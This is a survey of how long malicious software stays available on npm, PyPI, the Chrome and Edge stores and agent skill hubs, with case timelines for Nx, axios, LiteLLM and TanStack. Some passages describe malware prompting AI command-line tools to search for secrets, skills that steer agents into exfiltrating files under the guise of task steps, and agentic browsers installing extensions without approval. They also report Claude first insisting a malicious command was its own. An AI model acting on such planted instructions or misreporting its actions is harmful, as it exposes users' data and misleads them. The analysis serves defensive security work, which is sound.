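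PackageIntel measured how long a newly reported package takes to appear in such databases. It monitored 21 sources, including company blogs and social media, used a language model to extract the names of malicious packages, and compared the report dates with those in OSV and Snyk's commercial database. For 4,487 PyPI packages, the first public report came before the OSV entry. The gap was one day for just over half of them and under a week for most of the rest. For another 511 packages, the first public report and the OSV entry appeared on the same day.

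Snyk looks slower largely because of a single event. It entered 5,196 PyPI packages more than a week after the first report, and 4,916 of them belonged to a flood that the security company Phylum reported on February 24, 2023. Snyk added them all on March 7. They had nearly 200,000 downloads during those 11 days, or about 41 each, though many of those downloads may have been automated. The paper gives two figures for the overall share of PyPI packages that it recorded before Snyk, 70.3% in one place and 57.9% in another.

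Individual gaps can be much longer. OSV listed pipcryptov4 266 days after the first report, while Snyk listed it after two days. OSV listed gkjzjh146 after 226 days, and Snyk had not listed it when the researchers compared the two databases. Neither had listed urllib12, a look-alike of the widely used urllib3. OSV's entries for pipcryptov4 and two other late packages are all dated June 25, 2024, which suggests that someone added a backlog in bulk. These comparisons are now more than two years old, and the databases may have become faster.

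If the one-day gap is still typical, a lookup adds little protection for fresh installs from PyPI itself. PyPI handled 92% of its 2025 reports within 24 hours, so by the time a malicious package is in the database, PyPI will usually have stopped offering it. The lookup is more useful for copies that remain available after PyPI removes a package, such as those on a mirror or at a URL saved in an old uv lockfile. If a lookup finds nothing on a package uploaded an hour ago, that is hardly any evidence that the package is safe.

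## Hijacked releases of popular packages, 2018 to 2026

The malicious LiteLLM and telnyx versions stayed on PyPI for less than four hours, while the little-used look-alike package fabrice lasted more than three years. Much of the difference comes from the kind of attack. The LiteLLM and telnyx versions were hijacked releases, malicious versions of legitimate packages published by someone who had gained the right to publish them. A hijacked release reaches a package's users at once, without any of them mistyping a name, and someone is more likely to notice it because so many people install it.

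### Twelve attacks with stolen credentials

Santos-Grueiro provides the most careful measurements of how long such releases stay online, reconstructing 12 attacks from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. In six of them, the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. In the other six, the attacker had only a publishing token, which lets a program upload releases. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known case lasted 2.5 days.

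Advisories and postmortems gave an exact removal time for 17 releases and only an upper bound for 20, such as a note that a version had been removed "as of" a certain hour. The study inferred three more times and found none for the last release. Because many of these times are upper bounds, the true median may be somewhat below 3.1 hours. Registries removed 36 of the releases within a day, so a one-day waiting period would have kept those out. The other five were four versions of eslint-config-prettier (a set of code-checker settings) and one version of @rspack/core (a build tool).

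Two attacks account for 17 of the 41 releases. Attackers often publish several versions in a row, and a single takedown removes them all, so the later versions have shorter dwell times. The attack on the build tool Nx involved eight versions of the main package. The first was online for 4 hours and 12 minutes, but the median for the eight is about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The longer figure is how long new installs were at risk.

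The study included an attack only if an advisory or postmortem listed the malicious versions and attributed the attack to stolen credentials. This rule favors closely watched packages whose maintainers write up what happened. The study included only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many. The 12 attacks don't include cases like rpc-websocket 0.7.7, which went unreported for more than three years.

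A broader count in the same paper uses npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and includes 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 established packages. An advisory appeared within a day of publication for 76% of the versions and within a week for 83%, but took more than 30 days for 10%. These figures measure reporting delays, and npm may have removed many of the versions much earlier. In the Nx case, the advisory came three hours after the main takedown. Still, the evidence that malicious versions typically stay available for only a few hours is stronger for famous packages than for hijacked packages in general.

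### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, had about six million installs a week. The maintainers' advisory, available as OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), gives an unusually complete timeline, in US Eastern time.

On August 21, the team added an automated check that an outsider could trick into running commands. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team withdrew the check the next day, but it remained on old branches. The team believes an attacker used one of those branches on August 24 to steal the project's npm token.

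The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 PM on August 26. By 8:17 PM, the attacker had published six versions of nx itself. At 8:30 PM a user opened an issue on the project's GitHub page, and seven minutes later the attacker published two more versions. Another GitHub user contacted npm's support staff at 9:54 PM, and the team first noticed the issue at 9:58 PM. npm removed the malicious nx versions at 10:44 PM.

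Strumpflohner writes in the company's postmortem, *S1ngularity*, that complete removal took four hours. But in the advisory's timeline, two supporting packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after publication.

An install script in the malicious versions collected credentials and posted them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also tried prompting AI command-line tools on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to search for files that might be worth stealing. A machine that runs a coding agent is likely to have such a tool, often with permission to read the disk.

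Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the newest version of nx just to check its version number. Some victims who had no project that used Nx were therefore compromised just by opening the editor during those four hours. The advisory also lists AI agents among the less obvious ways an npm package can end up on a machine.

Because the stolen data went to public repositories, outsiders could count victims. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* gives an early count of more than 1,000 affected accounts. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* gives more than 1,400 repositories. A personal blog post, *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), gives the highest figures, 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. The totals don't all count the same thing, and none includes people who installed a malicious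 version but had no data posted to GitHub.

### axios, March 2026

The attack on axios began about two weeks before the malicious releases. According to the maintainer's description, which Solar Designer reposted, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the lead maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace. They then held a video meeting with what looked like several participants. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. They installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

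The attackers published the first malicious version of axios, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on March 31. At around 01:00 they added 0.30.4, for people still using the older release line. Outsiders detected the attack at about the same time, and users opened GitHub issues to report it. The attackers used the maintainer's account to delete those issues, so anyone who looked at the project's page soon afterwards may have seen no warning.

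At 01:38 another axios contributor proposed deprecating the versions, told the community about the deleted issues and contacted npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15 and the added package that carried the malicious script at 03:29. Trend Micro puts the takedown at about 03:30, which fits the second removal.

The table splits both attacks into stages.

| Stage | Nx | axios |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious version to first public alert | 1 hour 58 minutes | About 39 minutes |
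| First alert to first dated report to npm | 1 hour 24 minutes | About 38 minutes |
| Report to removal | 50 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| Total | 4 hours 12 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |

The malicious Nx versions were available mostly before anyone told npm about them, while the axios versions were available for longer after npm was told than before. npm may have known about the axios versions before 01:38, because the security company StepSecurity also reported them as malware. StepSecurity says its enterprise customers are the first to hear of an attack this serious.

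axios had more than 100 million downloads a week across its two lines, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. At an average rate, that would be about 1.7 million downloads during the attack, though many of them would have been of older, harmless versions. Tenable also cites StepSecurity's finding that over 12,000 software projects made contact with the attackers' server.

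### Worms that spread from package to package

Stolen credentials often include publishing rights to other packages. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on a developer's machine collects tokens, and attackers use them to hijack more packages, which reach more developers. The LiteLLM attack began with a token exposed through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy.

A worm automates this cycle. The Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm in 2025, and related ones followed in 2026. Such worms now dominate the numbers in Santos-Grueiro's census. Its 1,654 packages come from 33 incidents, 17 of which were waves, in which at least three packages were compromised in quick succession. The other 16 packages were attacked individually.

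On May 11, 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. One of the packages, @tanstack/react-router, had more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to Security Boulevard (2026). The malware looked up other packages that each victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. By the end of the day, the same group had compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from the AI company Mistral.

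Detection took only about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026) and the summary of TanStack's *Postmortem*, though the postmortem's timeline suggests closer to 30. But the maintainers couldn't take the versions down, because npm doesn't let owners withdraw a package that others depend on. They emailed npm at about 20:30 UTC, more than an hour after the first release, and at about 21:00 began marking the versions as deprecated, which adds a warning but doesn't stop an install. The postmortem describes the wait for npm to remove the files as "hours of delay".

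A worm is more dangerous than the dwell time of any single release suggests, because a token it steals in the first half hour still works after npm removes the release, unless the token's owner or the registry revokes it.

### The cases from August and November 2026

The attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen fits the earlier pattern. This npm package, which generates code for web applications, gets roughly 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*. On August 28, 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions between 20:00 and 20:21 UTC. Wiz (2026) counts only the eight stable versions, which it says were available for about three hours.

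The first public warnings came much sooner. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) went online 49 minutes after the first release. A fresh install could still pick up the malware after that. In *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, Sharma (2026) found that npm's "latest" label still pointed to malicious version 3.0.4 when that article appeared.

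In *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, Benamou (2026) places the malware in the same worm family as the May attacks. The malware surfaced about a day after arrests in Australia linked to a group called TeamPCP. Benamou suggests it might have come from leftover access or from someone else using the same tools.

Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (November 9, 2026) reports that attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to publish version 13.3.0 of @ethersphere/bee-js. It is unclear how long npm offered that version, so the case is not evidence for or against short dwell times. Dwell times of a few hours still seem normal for hijacks of well-known packages in late 2026, but the evidence so far is mainly the August case.

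### Why valid provenance is not enough

Provenance is a signed record of which source repository and automated build produced a release. It can expose an attacker who steals a token and uploads a release directly. Recent Nx releases had provenance but the malicious ones didn't, so the team could tell that its normal build hadn't produced them. Strumpflohner points out that the missing record didn't stop people from installing them.

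A package manager can enforce this comparison. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses a version with weaker publication evidence than an earlier version. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, across five of the 12 attacks. In the other seven attacks, the package had no earlier evidence to compare with. Only 17.5% of the packages in the census had any such evidence before they were attacked.

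Attackers could also adapt, because the rule checks that a record exists but not that it names the right repository. By the study's estimate, the attackers behind 15 of the 17 flagged releases could have passed the check by using the access they had to add a record of their own.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. If the rule compared releases only within the same version line, it would allow this fix, but it would also allow the malicious axios 0.30.4. The maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand from the same account that published 0.30.4, so the two releases had much the same publication record.

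Malware that comes through a project's own build system is a harder problem, because the release can have a valid and accurate record. The census found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher, an automated workflow that the registry has approved to publish the package. These were about 3% of the malicious versions, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

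At least three such attacks occurred in the summer half of 2026. In the TanStack case, the attacker planted files that the project's release workflow later loaded, and the malware then took a short-lived publishing credential from the running build. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the releases were authenticated through the project's legitimate trusted publisher. On June 1, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to insert malicious code without review, and the company's own build published it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts at least 32 affected packages, all with valid provenance. The August attack was simpler, because the project's workflow would publish the code in a proposed change if anyone wrote "npm publish" in a comment on it.

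In each case the provenance correctly identified where the release came from, but it can't show that the project's maintainers wanted that release or that the code is harmless. After it was attacked, Nx stopped using npm tokens and added a manual approval step to its build. A ban on token uploads would have stopped the 20 releases in the 12-attack study that came from a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account. The TanStack attacker didn't need a stored token, and according to the project's postmortem, its automated publishing process didn't include a review of each release. An approval step like the one at Nx might have caught the attack.

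### Who raised the alarm

In all the attacks with a known first alert, it came from outside the project.

| Attack | First alert after | Time online | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 1 hour 58 minutes | 4 hours 12 minutes for the main package | Users on GitHub |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | Users, including at least one victim |
| axios, March 2026 | About 39 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes | Security company and users |
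| telnyx, 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI's trusted reporters |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 to 30 minutes | Hours, exact time unclear | Outside researchers |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August 2026 | Within 49 minutes | About 3 hours | Outside researchers |
| bee-js, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Monitoring by security companies seems to speed up detection. In the three attacks where outside researchers or a security company clearly played a part, the first alert came within 49 minutes. For Nx and LiteLLM, where users raised the alarm, the first alert took more than an hour. Seven attacks are too few to prove much, and it isn't always clear from the accounts whether an attack was found by an automated system or by a researcher who happened to look.

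On March 24, 2026, an engineer at the company FutureSearch was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor automatically started a tool server that needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so the server's launcher downloaded the newest one. According to FutureSearch, the download happened to come at 10:58, six minutes after the attacker had uploaded that version.

The engineer noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the laptop froze with some 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that the engineer asked Claude to investigate, and that Claude at first insisted the suspicious command was its own ordinary way of running programs. After more questions, Claude found the malicious package in a local cache and reproduced the attack in a container. The engineer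 then reported the package to PyPI.

Sources disagree on the scale of that attack. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, based on an analysis of public download data. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's time window is probably the better one because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and a count that stopped after 46 minutes would have missed many later downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, from which PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs during the attack took the newest version instead of one fixed in advance.

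Other attackers also made mistakes or drew attention to themselves. The Nx malware left public repositories in its victims' accounts and tampered with their terminals so that opening one could shut down the computer. TanStack's attacker broke the project's automated tests, which made the attack easier to detect, according to the postmortem. By its estimate, a more careful attacker could have continued for hours longer.

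## Malicious extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature such as ad blocking or translation to a web browser. The main sources are Google's Chrome Web Store and Microsoft's Edge Add-ons store, and Edge users can install from either. Google and Microsoft review extensions before publishing them, while npm and PyPI publish packages without reviewing them first. Even so, malicious extensions have often stayed available for most of a year or longer, whereas package registries usually remove hijacked releases of popular packages within hours.

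### Review, updates and remote disabling

Every submission to the Chrome store goes through an automated review. Google's *Check on your review status* adds that some also need a manual review, especially if they request sensitive permissions. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions, large code changes and dangerous permission requests. Google bans deliberately obscured code but accepts minified code, which is also hard to read because developers have shortened names and removed spaces to compress it. Reviewers recheck published extensions periodically and when users report them.

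In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) compared the permissions that harmless and malicious extensions request. Harmless extensions most often asked for access to all websites at once, while malicious ones tended to list sites individually, many of them Google's national domains. A quarter of the malicious extensions listed at least 198 addresses. The researchers suspect that attackers listed sites individually to avoid an in-depth review.

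Extensions update differently from packages. Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them once the extension is idle, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. Companies can hold an extension at a fixed version, but ordinary users have nothing like a lockfile. A malicious update can therefore reach everyone who already has the extension, including people who installed it years ago and forgot about it, whereas a hijacked package mainly endangers people who make a fresh install while it is available.

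When Google classifies an extension as malware, Chrome disables it on every device and users can't turn it back on. npm has no comparable control over a package that is already on a developer's machine. 9to5Google reported that one version of The Great Suspender, a popular extension for putting unused tabs to sleep, had added a way to run almost any code on users' computers. Microsoft removed the extension from its store, but Google initially let it stay because a later update had reportedly taken the code out. In 2021, Google removed it as malware and disabled it for everyone who still had it.

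For other violations, Chrome waits several weeks before disabling the extension, and users can turn it back on. Existing users' protection therefore depends on the label Google chooses.

### 380 days from last update to removal

Google doesn't archive deleted extensions, so Hsu and colleagues used ChromeStats, a service that has copied the Chrome store's listings daily since July 2020 and records the reasons Google gives for removals. Between July 5, 2020 and May 1, 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions as malware. On average, they had last been updated 380 days before removal.

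The researchers call this figure a lower bound because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. An extension with three malicious versions, for example, counts only from the third. But some extensions fetch instructions from a server and can turn harmful without an update. If an extension turns harmful this way after its last update, the figure is too high.

The longest case was TeleApp, whose developer last updated it on December 13, 2013. Google identified it as malware 3,105 days (about eight and a half years) later, on June 14, 2022.

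A few large groups strongly influence this result, as they do the 209-day average for packages. One developer, listed as newtabexperience.com, accounts for 1,041 of the malware removals, or a tenth of the total. Most of its extensions replaced the browser's new-tab page with a wallpaper of, for example, a pop band or a basketball team. One group of 863 extensions with matching code consisted mainly of such wallpapers, and Google removed almost all of them as malware within a five-day period in October 2020. If that was one decision, it set the recorded duration for more than 800 entries. When Hsu and colleagues finished collecting data, the same developer still had 434 extensions in the store.

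### What the survival curves show

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, visited the Chrome store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and recorded 366,617 extensions. By the end, 52% had left the store, about four in five of them because Google took them down. The researchers also recorded whether Google labelled each takedown as malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation.

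The researchers then looked for extensions that Google might have missed. Their software listed each extension's settings and the browser functions it called, and grouped extensions with similar lists. The groups in which at least one extension had been taken down contained 100,957 extensions, 17,021 of which were still online. The researchers treated every extension in these groups as a probable violation and estimated how long each stayed online, counting from the release of its latest version.

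Because some extensions were still online when the study ended, the researchers used survival curves. Suppose a study follows four extensions. The store removes one after 100 days and another after 300. The other two are still online when the study ends, one after 200 days of observation and the other after 400. The survival curve starts at 100% and drops to 75% on day 100. On day 200, one extension leaves the calculation, but the curve doesn't drop because nobody removed it. On day 300, the store removes one of the remaining two, so the curve falls by half, to 37.5%. The median is the day the curve first reaches 50% or less, which here is day 300. Using only the two removed extensions would give a median of 200 days.

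The method assumes that extensions still online face the same chance of removal as others of their age. Here are the medians from Moreno and colleagues:

| Group | Median time online |
|---|---|
| Labeled malware | 282 days |
| Labeled minor policy violation | 443 days |
| Labeled policy violation | 743 days |
| All probable violations, including those still online | 581 days |

The 581-day median covers both removed extensions and similar ones that Google had left online. Some of those still online may be harmless. One group contains 878 apps that show a single website on a public terminal, and 717 of them were still in the store. The researchers acknowledge that such apps are hard to judge without checking the websites they open. If many of the 17,021 break no rule, Google will never remove them, and including them makes the median too long.

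A rule change also affects the measured time to removal. In June 2021, Google banned developers from publishing many extensions with nearly the same function, and gave wallpapers as an example. If Google removed a wallpaper extension from 2019 under this rule, it would count as two years of slow enforcement, although the rule didn't exist for most of that time.

An extension normally gets the malware label only when Google removes it, so the 282-day median for malware avoids the first problem and is close to an ordinary median of completed cases. For the same reason, it leaves out malware that Google hasn't found.

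Of the extensions that Google removed for any kind of violation, only 4% came down within a week and 13% within a month, while 59% stayed up for more than a year.

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures of 380 and 282 days suggest. Both generally measure the time from an extension's latest version to its removal, and both use Google's labels. But the 380-day figure is a mean, raised by long cases like TeleApp, while the 282-day figure is a median. The samples also differ, because Moreno and colleagues timed only extensions that resembled others, which seem to make up about half of Google's takedowns, while Hsu and colleagues included malware unlike anything else in the store.

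### Wallpapers and the malware label

Both studies rely on Google's malware labels, which Google applies inconsistently. New-tab extensions, mostly wallpapers, make up 83% of the extensions in the 65 largest groups that Moreno and colleagues found. In one group of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpapers, Google labeled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor violations. In another group of about 1,800, it labeled 255 as malware. The researchers examined a sample by hand and found no meaningful difference in behavior between those labeled malware and the rest.

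These two groups account for 1,077 of the 5,647 malware labels in the dataset, or nearly a fifth. Many of these wallpapers can see a user's most visited sites and some redirect searches, so they aren't necessarily harmless. But a median that includes so many of them is an unreliable guide to how long a password-stealing extension would stay in the store. The uneven labels also affect users, because Chrome forcibly disabled some of these wallpapers and let people keep others that did the same thing.

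The researchers also read the code of 90 extensions that had the malware label and at least 100,000 users each. They found no clear reason for the label in 29 of them. Others were plainly malicious, including twelve that loaded a hidden script that checked the user's country and, for people in the United States, sent every web address they visited to an outside server.

The label on a removal can also change later. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, presented in February 2026) describes an extension for watching the Chinese video site Youku that left the Chrome store in July 2024 with no published reason. In March 2025 the published reason changed to malware, although nobody had updated the extension since its removal. Of the 216,299 removals in the paper's data, 72% have no published reason, so it is impossible to tell whether Google or the developer removed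 those extensions.

This may help explain why the studies count such different amounts of malware. Hsu and colleagues counted 10,426 cases by May 2023. Moreno and colleagues observed for longer but counted 5,647 by March 2024, and Chaudhry and colleagues counted 6,382 a year later. None of the papers explains the difference.

### Copies that came back

Google's review also lets through extensions that closely resemble ones it has already removed. Moreno and colleagues estimate that 86% of the probable violations were of this kind. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical background script. Google removed three for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed during those months. A search for matching code after the first removal would have found the other eight.

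Some malicious extensions return to the store under the same identity. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had reappeared in the Chrome store and that Google had removed as malware at some point. Some of these may have been safe when they returned, if the developer had fixed the problem or Google had removed them by mistake.

In August 2026, Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that each publisher now gets two extensions by default and can ask for more. This should make it harder for a new account to publish hundreds of wallpaper extensions, but established publishers keep enough slots for everything they already have online. The limit would do less against attackers who spread their extensions over many accounts. In a large Edge campaign that Microsoft broke up in 2026, the operator used more than 90 accounts for 119 extensions, an average of about 1.3 per account.

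### Removed from Chrome, still on Edge

Because Chrome and Edge share most of their code, developers often publish the same extension in both stores. Chaudhry and colleagues used this overlap to test whether removing malware from one store leads to its removal from the other. ChromeStats had matched about 6,000 extensions across the stores by name, developer and description. The researchers selected the pairs in which Google had removed the Chrome version as malware, then compared the code of the two versions.

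A plain text comparison often failed, because minifying the same program twice can produce different names throughout. So the researchers also compared the structure of the code with the names taken out. This left 28 pairs in which an Edge version that Microsoft had never removed was nearly identical to the Chrome malware. After reading and running the code, they confirmed malicious behavior in 13 Edge extensions.

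Eleven of the 13 were still available in March 2025, when the main study period ended. They had about 134,000 users and had stayed on Edge for a mean of 551 days after Google removed their counterparts. They were available for longer than that in total, because the count starts at Google's removal. The mean also covers only extensions that Microsoft had missed, so it doesn't represent the typical delay between the stores. Across all 13, the mean was 480 days. Microsoft had removed 26 of a broader group of 63 Edge extensions whose Chrome counterparts were removed as malware.

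One of the 11 was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the cookies that keep people logged in to Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version on August 29, 2024. The developer then updated the Edge version twice without removing the code that stole the cookies.

On December 16, 2025, the researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft, including the screen recorder. Microsoft removed three the same day and two the next. The screen recorder had stayed on the Edge store for 474 days after its removal from Chrome, but was gone within a day of the report. As on PyPI, most of the delay came before the store received a report.

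Google has been slower in a comparable case. In May 2024, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues reported to Google 40 malicious extensions that had about 11 million users (*It's not Easy*, 2025). Google replied in August, acknowledging some of the findings. By September 2025, 17 of the extensions were gone, developers had updated another 17, and six were unchanged. The paper gives no dates for the individual removals, so some may have been quick. Microsoft also had an easier decision, because Google had already judged nearly the same code to be malware.

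The matching probably misses some cases. Malicious extensions changed their developer names more often than other extensions did, and an extension with a new name and developer in the second store may not show up as a match.

### Extensions that turned malicious later

Removal times for 2025 and 2026 come mostly from individual campaigns, especially the largest and longest. In July 2025, researchers at Koi Security described 18 Chrome and Edge extensions that tracked people's browsing and had more than 2.3 million downloads. TechSpot notes that many had been available for years and that some carried "Featured" or "Verified" store badges. Google is now ending its "Featured" badge, which Bay calls a less meaningful sign of quality than it used to be.

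The ShadyPanda campaign, which became public in December 2025, relied on automatic updates. TechRadar's *4.3 million have installed this malicious browser extension on Chrome and Edge* reports that 145 extensions behaved normally for years before updates added cookie theft, search hijacking and the ability to run code sent from outside. Google removed the extensions in its store, and Microsoft was slower to act.

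It is hard to measure how long an extension was malicious if it was harmless when first uploaded. Counting from the first upload would include the harmless years, while counting from the last update would miss any earlier malicious versions. The most useful starting point is the first malicious version, but finding it means reading old versions one by one, which isn't practical for 10,000 extensions.

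Malware can pass a review that includes both automated tests and people. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 90 accounts and was active in this form from March 2024 to April 2026. Its 119 Edge extensions had about 2.6 million users and worked as the ad blockers, translators and video downloaders they claimed to be. Some hid code inside image files. Others downloaded an image with hidden code after installation, so the package Microsoft reviewed didn't contain it.

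The malicious code stayed inactive for three to five and a half days after installation. Some versions then ran it only one time in ten, and delayed it further if the user had opened the browser's developer tools. The operator's server also checked each request and sent an empty reply unless the request came from a genuine infected browser. Once active, the code could steal Google passwords and two-factor login codes. Microsoft says it has removed all the extensions. The 25-month figure covers the whole campaign, during which the operator kept replacing the extensions Microsoft removed, so it doesn't show how long a typical extension stayed available.

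Both stores also have more to review. Bay reports that submissions rose significantly during 2026, which lengthened Google's reviews until the company reorganized them. Windows Central's *AI Vibe coding is moving so fast* reports that Microsoft has automated some of its checks to keep up. Neither company has published figures on how this has affected how long malware stays online.

### Agents that install extensions

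The only direct evidence of AI agents installing browser extensions seems to be a brief observation in a 2026 Microsoft report on fake AI assistants in the Chrome store. These extensions put a chatbot in the browser's sidebar and secretly collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the web addresses they visited. They were reportedly installed about 900,000 times. In some cases, agentic browsers, in which a language model can navigate and click for the user, downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval. Microsoft attributes this to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions, but doesn't name the browsers or say how often this happened.

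One of these extensions was called "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and more". OX Security exposed it in December 2025, and Google removed it in January 2026. By then it had more than 300,000 installs and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* reports that in August it was back in the store and collecting data again.

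An agent that compared ratings would have had no reason to avoid a malicious extension. In Hsu and colleagues' data, the malicious extensions that had ratings had a median score of 4.997, against 5 for harmless ones. Looking an extension up in a malware database wouldn't have helped much either. Rosenzweig and colleagues submitted 7,140 extensions that Google had already removed as malware to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 70 security products. Only 173 of them were flagged by two or more products.

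The harm from such an install depends partly on which browser profile (the stored logins, settings and extensions) the agent uses. If the agent starts each task with an empty profile and deletes it afterwards, an extension that waits three days will probably never become active. If the agent works in the user's everyday profile, the extension stays after the task with access to the user's logged-in accounts, and keeps updating itself until someone removes it or the browser maker disables it.

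## Stores for agent skills and tool servers

ClawHub is a store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that suddenly became popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang found in *After the Party* (2026) that ClawHub's listings nearly doubled in three months, to 65,175 in June. The hosting company Vercel runs another large skill store, skills.sh. Tool servers have marketplaces such as Smithery and mcp.so. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) also counts npm as a registry for tool servers.

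### What the agent downloads

A skill is usually a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which contains instructions that the agent loads into its context. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the agent may then open other documents in the folder, run bundled scripts or call other tools, all with the agent's own privileges. If the user lets the agent read private files and run commands, a skill's author can try to use that access through the skill. The same skill can do much less in a harness that blocks commands.

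Many harmless skills need broad access. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, such as reading credentials or deleting data, and found at least one in 85% of them. Signs of running shell commands appeared in 58% and of network access in 57%. These text matches indicate what a skill might ask an agent to do, not what happens when it runs.

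Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script uploads the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a check has to read both together to see the problem. (The server's address contains the name of a published research attack, SkillJect, so this skill may have been a demonstration.)

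An attacker doesn't need to include a script, because the agent can collect files with commands it already has, or download a program and run it. Unit 42 points out that this requires no conventional exploit. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analyzes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes how attackers make theft look like progress on the user's task, for example by presenting access to passwords as "authentication setup". One skill, project-init, made every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

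Tool servers often have their own access to data. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* lists source code, access keys, databases and private conversations among the things these servers can reach.

### The test of eleven marketplaces

OX Security submitted a proof-of-concept malicious tool server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it, according to its April 2026 report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. In a later summary, the company added that the nine did no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission. That leaves the result at one marketplace unexplained.

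npm and PyPI would probably have failed this test as well, but on PyPI outside researchers often report malware within a couple of hours. The OX result is about acceptance, so it gives no dwell time for the marketplaces.

Checking a submission once would not be enough either. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in a tool-server registry for 89 days and found that they change after publication. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content that someone checked and regularly rechecking the whole registry.

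What a skill does can also change after it has been scanned. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) describes a harmless fake skill that a security firm built in June 2026. It passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA because its payload was behind an outside link, which the firm could change after the scan. The firm promoted the skill through a marketplace and an Instagram ad, and it reportedly reached about 26,000 agents.

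### Three weeks on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and waited until people were installing the copies before making them malicious. The date comes from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker copies Paperclip's code and skills to a GitHub account with a similar name |
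| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still harmless |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied program, but not to the skills |
| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious instructions to the skills |
| August 1 | Zenity Labs finds the skills, late in the day |
| August 2 | Vercel and GitHub remove them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The skills were in the store for 28 days and were malicious for 22 of those days. They kept the installs and ranking they had gained while harmless, much as a browser extension keeps its users when an update makes it malicious.

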